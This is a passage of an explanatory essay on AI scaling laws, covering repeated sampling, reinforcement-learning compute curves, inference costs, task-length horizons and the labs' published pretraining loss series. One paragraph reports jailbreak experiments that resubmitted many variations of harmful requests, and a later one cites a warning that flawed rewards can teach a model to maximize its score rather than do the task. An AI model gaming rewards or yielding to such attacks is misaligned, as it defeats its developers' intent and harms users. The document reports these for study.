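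Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let models try each benchmark problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a sample of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

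They fitted coverage c with the formula

ln c ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are negative constants. It has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' formula for benchmark accuracy, with attempts in place of training compute, so at high coverage the share of unsolved problems falls as a power law in the number of attempts. The fit was good for most combinations of model and benchmark but clearly poor for some, including one on formal mathematical proofs.

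Each problem therefore follows an exponential, while the benchmark as a whole follows a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by the spread of success rates. The failure rate fell exponentially on each of the 128 mathematics problems they checked. But problems where p is tiny slow the fall of the average, like the rare items in Hutter's table. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), with b now a positive number, the average failure rate falls only as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies that the density has this form near p = 0.

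If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), so halving the failure rate takes about twice as many attempts. Real benchmarks can be less favourable. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 82.9% on the mathematics problems after 100 attempts and 98.4% after 10,000. The number of unsolved problems fell about elevenfold while attempts rose a hundredfold, which implies that b is roughly 0.5 and that each halving of the failure rate takes about four times as many attempts. This estimate is crude because only two of the 128 problems were still unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

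The theory also explains an exception. Other researchers had tried to get several models to answer harmful requests by submitting many variations of each one. For most models the average failure rate followed a power law, but for one it fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this model had answered every request within the allotted attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline. The power law therefore depends on the problems in the set as well as on the model, and removing the hardest problems from a benchmark would make its curve exponential.

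They used this to forecast coverage. They estimated the distribution of success rates and calculated the curve of coverage against attempts from it, instead of extending the curve directly. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error, or with the same error from 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user with 10,000 answers still has to find the correct one. This is easy for proofs that a computer can check and programs with good tests. For ordinary mathematics questions, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and choosing the answer that another model rated highest. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose by more than 15 points, while the best of these methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.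 Choosing the most common answer cannot work on the hardest problems, where the correct answer may turn up only once in 1,000 attempts.

Even automatic checks make errors that more attempts cannot fix. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program, and 35 of 122 programming contest problems had tests that rejected some solutions listed as correct.

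When answers can be checked reliably, repeated attempts with a cheaper model can solve more problems for less money than single attempts with a more expensive one. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite with five attempts per problem, for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

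In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems during training, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Developers use it to turn a model that has learned to predict text into one that reasons at length before it answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how a model's success rate rises with this kind of training. They fitted

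R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The result is an S-curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis.

They preferred this formula because it gave more stable fits than a power law, but the two are closely related. When C is much larger than C_mid, the distance to the ceiling is approximately

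A − R ≈ (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B

which is a power law with exponent B, like the curve of reducible loss above its floor. The exponents are far larger than those for loss. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the team's best method. Moving from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute, so at B = 2 it takes only four times as much.

The forecasts held up well over a short range. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. For a larger model, they extended a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Both tests extrapolate less than threefold, so they provide little evidence about the next hundredfold increase in compute.

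The main obstacle is the low ceiling. Even with the best method, more training of the same kind would never get the 8-billion-parameter model much beyond a 61% success rate on these mathematics problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the method from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling, and a larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The formula holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it can predict how much compute is needed to approach a ceiling but not to raise it.

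### Ord's estimates from the o1 charts

OpenAI has published less detail, but its charts come from much stronger models. Its o1 charts plot competition accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used to answer. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compared the slopes and found that a hundredfold increase in answering compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold.

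Ord compared both with ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. Earlier estimates suggested that the same improvement would take about 1,000 times as much compute for answering, and Ord doubled the orders of magnitude to get 1,000,000 times for reinforcement learning. The early gains still added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. In his illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

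If the score runs from 0 to 100%, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in compute to go from 20% to 80% implies a B of 0.3 in Khatri and colleagues' formula. Their own B was about 2. The two figures are hard to compare, because Khatri and colleagues tested on problems from the same collection as the training problems and measured progress towards a ceiling well below 100%. Still, the gap is large enough that Ord's factor should not be treated as a general property of reinforcement learning.

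Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar objection. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, the slopes are based on a few points, and better algorithms can change them. For example, the best method in Khatri and colleagues' comparison had more than twice the slope of a widely used one. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

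Ord's evidence on longer reasoning is stronger because its charts have numbered axes. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that Ord assumed Anthropic had built it from. Ord first estimated how much better the new model was when both wrote answers of the same length, then attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the new model gained 6 points at equal length and 28 more from writing up to 30 times as much. Longer answers accounted for 82% of the gain there, 63% on graduate-level science questions and 92% on another mathematics test. These figures cover one model from one company, at the first step from ordinary to reasoning models.

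In the o1 chart, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of answer length. Forethought points out that repeated independent attempts, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments, also produce a straight line over much of their range. The chart alone therefore cannot show that longer reasoning is more efficient than repeated attempts, although Forethought guesses that it is.

### Whether the cost of AI work is rising

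Answering costs money every time a model is used, so it matters whether recent progress depends on spending ever more per task. Forethought gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the most expensive version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle. An untrained person would do the same puzzle for about $3. Forethought estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year, which would close that gap in five years. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which would close it in three to four.

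Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used METR's chart of how the length of task an agent can complete grows with spending. He divided the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it, and compared the resulting hourly rate with the human rate of about $120. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, and those that could handle longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Costs also rose steeply as each agent approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord concluded that unsustainable growth in spending explains part of METR's trend.

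Greenblatt (2026) disputes this in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post for the research organisation Redwood Research. A person charges about twice as much for twice the work, so if an agent's cost also doubles when the length of its tasks doubles, it stays at the same fraction of the human cost. Progress of this kind can continue indefinitely without making AI uncompetitive. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for progress that comes from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. He expects each model to have a range in which cost grows in proportion to task length, followed by a range in which returns diminish, as with GPT-5. A better model extends the proportional range to longer tasks. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came this way, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International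 Mathematical Olympiad.

Ord and Greenblatt agree on the test, since Ord also writes that AI would remain as competitive as before if costs grew in step with task length. They disagree about how costs have actually grown, and neither has the data to settle it. Greenblatt's charts use invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Ord's use real numbers, but for only a few models, and he warns that METR's price estimates for the OpenAI models were at the expensive end and may be several times too high. Greenblatt's distinction does refute the simpler argument that progress must be unsustainable because agents use far more compute per task than they used to. Settling the disagreement would require measuring whether the cost of the longest tasks that agents can do has been doubling faster than the length of those tasks.

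### The price of the next equal gain

The table uses each curve to estimate the resources needed for one more step of improvement. The reinforcement-learning row for a fixed set-up assumes B = 2 and a model already well past the midpoint of its curve. The rows based on the o1 charts apply only between about 20% and 80% accuracy.

| Use of compute | Form of the curve | Cost of the next equal gain |
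|---|---|---|
| Training on examples chosen with a perfect ranking | Exponential in examples kept | A fixed number of extra examples to halve the error, chosen from twice the pool |
| Training on examples chosen with an imperfect ranking | Power law in the long run | The same factor per halving as without selection |
| Repeated attempts at one problem | Exponential | About 0.7/p more attempts to halve the chance of failure |
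| Repeated attempts across a benchmark | Power law | About 4× the attempts to halve the unsolved share (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics) |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed model and problems | S-curve | 1.4× the compute to halve the distance to the ceiling, which no amount can pass |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 chart | Logarithmic | 4.6× the compute for 10 more points |
| Longer reasoning, o1 chart | Logarithmic | 2.2× the compute for 10 more points |

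A small factor in the last column can still mean a high total cost, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning or repeated attempts at every use. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times the compute per answer to do equally well. Training the smaller model therefore reduces total compute only if the original would have used less than about 4% of its training compute to answer questions over its lifetime. Ord reports that the major companies already spend more on running their models than on training them. For a popular product, extra training is thus a much cheaper way to improve performance, while a smaller model with longer reasoning can make sense for a few very hard problems. Longer reasoning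 also has limits. MIRI found that performance stops improving beyond a certain answer length and that models with more training score higher at any given amount of compute per answer.

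## From loss to ability: benchmark scores and length of tasks

A model's abilities may change a lot while its loss changes little. OpenAI measures its models' loss on the company's own code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 nats per token, and the first model to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems had a loss of about 0.76. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct token therefore rose only from 40% to 47%.

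The unknown floor may account for part of the contrast. If the floor for this code is 0.61 nats, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 halved the reducible loss, but if it is 0.30, the drop removed only a quarter of it. The rest comes from how small errors add up over a long task and how tests turn errors into scores.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

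n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

When the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p, is small, ln(p) is close to −ε, so n is about 0.69/ε.

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. On a test of single steps, the score would rise by only half a percentage point.

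Doubling the task length takes as much compute as halving the error per step. If that error follows a power law, ε = a·C^(−γ), then task length does too, with n about (0.69/a)·C^γ. As an illustration, suppose the error per step is proportional to the reducible loss on the refitted Chinchilla curve, where γ is 0.178. Each doubling of task length then takes 49 times the compute, and four doublings take nearly 6 million times. Task length would grow exponentially with compute only if the error per step fell exponentially with compute.

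*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. For the task length to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the reliability per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each gain in reliability is smaller than the last, although the length doubles each time.

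The paper is right that accuracy near 100% is a poor guide to progress, but its abstract is easy to misread where it describes small gains in accuracy as compounding into "exponential improvements" in task length. In the formula, length is inversely proportional to error. Length therefore grows exponentially over time only if error falls exponentially, and the formula doesn't explain why it would.

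### Steps that depend on each other

Sinha and colleagues also tested the formula's assumptions with a task that was easy except for its length. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first.

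Five of the seven models almost always got the first step right, but even the best one had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. If steps were independent and the error rate constant, each step, including the first, would have been about 95.5% reliable. The error rate must therefore have risen after the first step.

To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a record of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were more accurate with a long history but were still prone to self-conditioning, while models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.

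Another test measured how many steps reasoning models could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, the models would make one error in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, which means per-step reliabilities of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5 would then be less than 0.2 percentage points more reliable per step than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it completed tasks 18 times as long.

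Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of larger models was shrinking, but they tested at most four sizes from any one family and did not fit a scaling law. Their experiment therefore can't distinguish a power law from an exponential.

Outside such experiments, a model can often notice a mistake and undo it. If it catches 90% of its errors, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as an uncorrected rate of 0.1%, and the task length it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. If more compute lowers both the error rate and the share of errors the model misses, each as a power law with an exponent of 0.178, the exponents add up. Length then still grows as a power law in compute, but doubling it takes 7 times the compute instead of 49.

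Success rates on real work also depart from the formula. If steps were independent and equally hard, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 post about the company's own research, estimates that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring this predicts about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the estimate was 35%. In March the estimates had been 23% and 13%, whereas squaring predicts 5% for the longer tasks.

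This is probably because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Success may fall exponentially with length for each kind of task while the average over all kinds falls more slowly, as with the items in Hutter's lookup table.

### Scores that jump

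A test can turn a smooth decline in loss into what looks like a sudden new ability. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the average loss on these tokens is ℓ, the model gives the whole answer a probability of e^(−20ℓ). In the table, ℓ halves from each row to the next.

| Loss per token of the answer | Typical probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
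|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 61% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 78% |

If ℓ follows a power law in compute with no floor, each row takes the same multiple of the previous row's compute. On a test with 100 such questions, the first model would probably score 0 and the next three about 2, 14 and 37. A chart of ℓ against compute would show steady progress from the start, but someone who saw only the scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

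If ℓ = a·C^(−α), the formula for the whole answer becomes −ln(score) = 20a·C^(−α). Krajewski and colleagues use a formula of the same form to predict benchmark accuracy from compute, so a power law in the loss can produce the S-curves they fitted.

Another route to an S-curve starts from the difficulty of the questions. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the statistical model behind a combined mathematics score gives the probability of a correct answer as

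P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, raising θ by 1 can lift P from 38% to 62% on a question of medium difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% on one that is already easy. If ability rises steadily as the loss falls, the score is an S-curve in the loss. Progress then seems slow while the test is too hard, fast for a while, and slow again once the test is too easy.

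The choice of metric can also hide a jump. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires arithmetic, and a model suddenly learns to do it, which cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 0.1. The average loss falls by about 0.003, much less than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between repeated runs. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial problem, abrupt drops in the loss on single subtasks were likewise not visible in the average. Jumps in scores and smooth loss curves are therefore both weak evidence about whether a sudden change occurred inside the model.

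### Trends over time

Most tests are useful for only a few years before models get nearly everything right. METR's time horizon avoids this by ranking tasks by how long they take a skilled person. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the original version combined three sets of tasks. The easiest had 66 software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

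Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few to show its limits. METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

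A power law in compute can produce this exponential trend if compute grows exponentially, but only with a much larger exponent than the one for loss. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Forethought estimated, task length has to grow as about the 0.93 power of effective compute to match METR's trend. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, task length would grow by only 56% a year. Either the error per step falls far faster than the loss as compute grows, or much of the growth in task length has come from something other than lower loss.

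Epoch AI compared eight curves for progress over time, including a straight line, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It used four measures of progress: its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; the combined mathematics score; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the early results, tested how well they predicted the later ones, then added one more result to the fit and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

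On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not which curve it follows. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, but notes that it had little early data for this measure.

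Whether a trend counts as linear or exponential also depends on the scale. A straight line on a scale built from the formula for P above means that the odds of answering a given question correctly grow exponentially, while on METR's logarithmic chart it means that task length does.

### Why a trend in time is not a trend in compute

None of these charts has compute on its horizontal axis, and ability can rise faster without compute growing faster. METR investigated such a case at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the capabilities index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own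 research.

Others explain the same trend differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

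Epoch AI has tried to separate the two contributions by combining capability scores with data on training compute. It estimated that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much compute to reach the same ability. Models with the same score can therefore have taken very different amounts of compute, depending on when developers trained them.

### Task lengths in real work

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, objects that the measured task lengths are much longer than those AI can handle in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI performed in their own research. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

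He compares these with benchmark-based estimates that are 41 and 33 times longer. Those estimates rely on a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Epoch AI reports that the index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the rule implies about two and a half doublings in ten months.

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for people with general skills, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Differences between the tasks could account for the rest. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks all had automatic scoring and involved no other agents, and that few penalised mistakes or required careful use of limited resources.

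A constant gap would delay the trend without changing its shape. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks allow a rough check. METR's type of curve, drawn through the two figures for each month, gives these lengths:

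| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% lengths are long extrapolations because each curve has only two points, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that the tasks agents can do very reliably have barely got longer. The 50% length, however, grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. Most of the improvement was on long tasks that the agents had usually failed before. Naam's figures are more relevant to someone who needs reliable results without checking them, while the 50% length may matter more to someone who can check the result and try again.

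### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to ability when developers change how they train a model after pretraining, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI's proposal that developers use loss to set shared limits on AI development.

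*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the figures he used. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 nats while the score rose by 22 points. If the rule of five points per doubling also holds for Anthropic's version of the index, that rise corresponds to more than four doublings of task length. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

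OpenAI acknowledged this weakness when it proposed the metric, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. The blogger Zvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. This would help explain why task lengths have grown so much faster than the loss exponent suggests.

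GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

Loss is more informative about ability when models get similar training after pretraining. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and a score 10 points higher. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) likewise finds that loss still tracks perceived performance surprisingly well. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which is necessary to work out how much compute each reduction took.

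## The laboratories' own loss records

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their most capable models. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such data as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI released the first long public series of these losses in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. Both companies plotted loss against calendar dates, so outsiders can see how fast pretraining has improved but not how much compute each improvement took.

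### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI measured the loss of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning, on one fixed sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Later models have gone below 0.8, and the one that began solving open mathematics problems was at about 0.76. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

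All of these losses are below the floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats fitted to the Chinchilla runs. They can be lower because each dataset has its own floor, and code is much more predictable than ordinary web text.

The decline was uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. It had fallen by less than 0.01 more by o3 in April 2025, although GPT-4.5 had reached 0.876 shortly before. Most of the remaining drop came in 2026. Raschka takes the series as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau.

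Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger increase in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove nearly half of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.61 nats, but only 15% of it if the floor is 0.30. If ability depends on the reducible loss, the same drop of 0.07 nats could bring a very large improvement or a modest one. Nobody can test Pachocki's expectation directly while the floor is unknown.

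### Why Anthropic's curve cannot be compared by height

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

The units differ because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500 nats. If one company's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) produces 250 tokens and the other's produces 200, the first company will report 2.0 nats per token and the second 2.5. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the text's length in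 bytes, a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

That would leave data as the source of the difference. One company's test text may be more repetitive than the other's, or closer to its models' training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, but it would do badly on any token containing a Z. If these were 1% of the test tokens and the loss on each rose by 10 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.1 nats, more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

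Two companies' losses can be compared directly if they use the same text and tokenizer. Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer, reports a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model.

Comparing the shapes of loss curves is safer but can still mislead. Using a different tokenizer throughout multiplies every loss by roughly the same factor, so a sevenfold change in slope stays sevenfold. But different text can have a different loss floor, and its loss can fall at a different rate as training improves, so changing the text can change the shape.

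### The break in February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss series, leaving out the company's latest internal model. On these lines, the loss falls by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 nats in the nine months to November 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before that February.

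The exact ratio deserves little weight. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. With only 13 models, a few points can change the fit considerably. The first line also averages over two different periods, the large drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and the nearly flat stretch that followed. Starting at GPT-4 would make the break even sharper. Looking only at the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would show that loss had fallen quickly before.

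Still, loss clearly fell much faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. A power law with steady growth in compute predicts instead that the yearly drop in nats gets smaller, because the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year.

### What a chart against dates can say about the law

A break in a chart against dates does not refute a power law in compute, because other things change between one model and the next. The simplest way to include them is to write the loss as

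L = E + A·(Q·C)^(−γ)

where C is the physical compute used in pretraining and Q is the efficiency of the methods and data relative to some starting date. Their product is effective compute. The other symbols are as before: E is the floor, A sets the scale and γ is the compute exponent. Subtracting E, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

yearly fall in loss = γ·(L − E)·(c + q)

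where c and q are the growth rates of C and Q, expressed as the yearly increase in their natural logarithms. At the moment of the break, L has the same value on both lines. If the exponent and floor also stay the same, γ·(L − E) cancels when we divide one slope by the other. The sum c + q must therefore have become 7.1 times as large, whatever the values of the floor and the exponent.

A 7.1-fold increase in a growth rate raises the yearly growth factor to the power of 7.1. If effective compute had been growing 1.3-fold a year, it would have to start growing 6.4-fold, and if it had been doubling, 137-fold. If OpenAI's pretraining had already followed the twelvefold yearly growth that Forethought estimated for the industry, the new factor would be about 46 million, which is absurd. So a power law with fixed constants can explain the break only if OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining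 grew slowly before 2026.

The table shows the estimated growth for two possible floors. The estimates assume a loss of 0.90 at the start of the year and use the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla curve, 0.178, which may be wrong for code.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Growth for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 nats | 1.2× | 5.4× |
| 0.61 nats | 1.6× | about 76× |

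Twelvefold growth would lower the loss in a year by 0.21 with the lower floor and by 0.10 with the higher one. The pace in 2026 lies between these figures, so it is roughly what ordinary scaling would produce. On these assumptions, the slow years before 2026 are the ones that need explaining.

An exponential law could also produce the break, even if compute kept growing at the same rate. If the reducible loss is proportional to e^(−C/k), it barely moves while C is much smaller than k and then drops quickly. Suppose C is 2% of k in the first year and grows fourfold annually. Over four years, the reducible loss is then 98%, 92%, 73% and 28% of its original value. Plotted by date, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden acceleration.

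OpenAI's series can't distinguish this from a power law with faster growth in effective compute. The controlled training runs strongly favour the power law, but at much smaller scales. A direct test on frontier models would require the training compute of each of the 13 models and some measure of how much methods improved between them.

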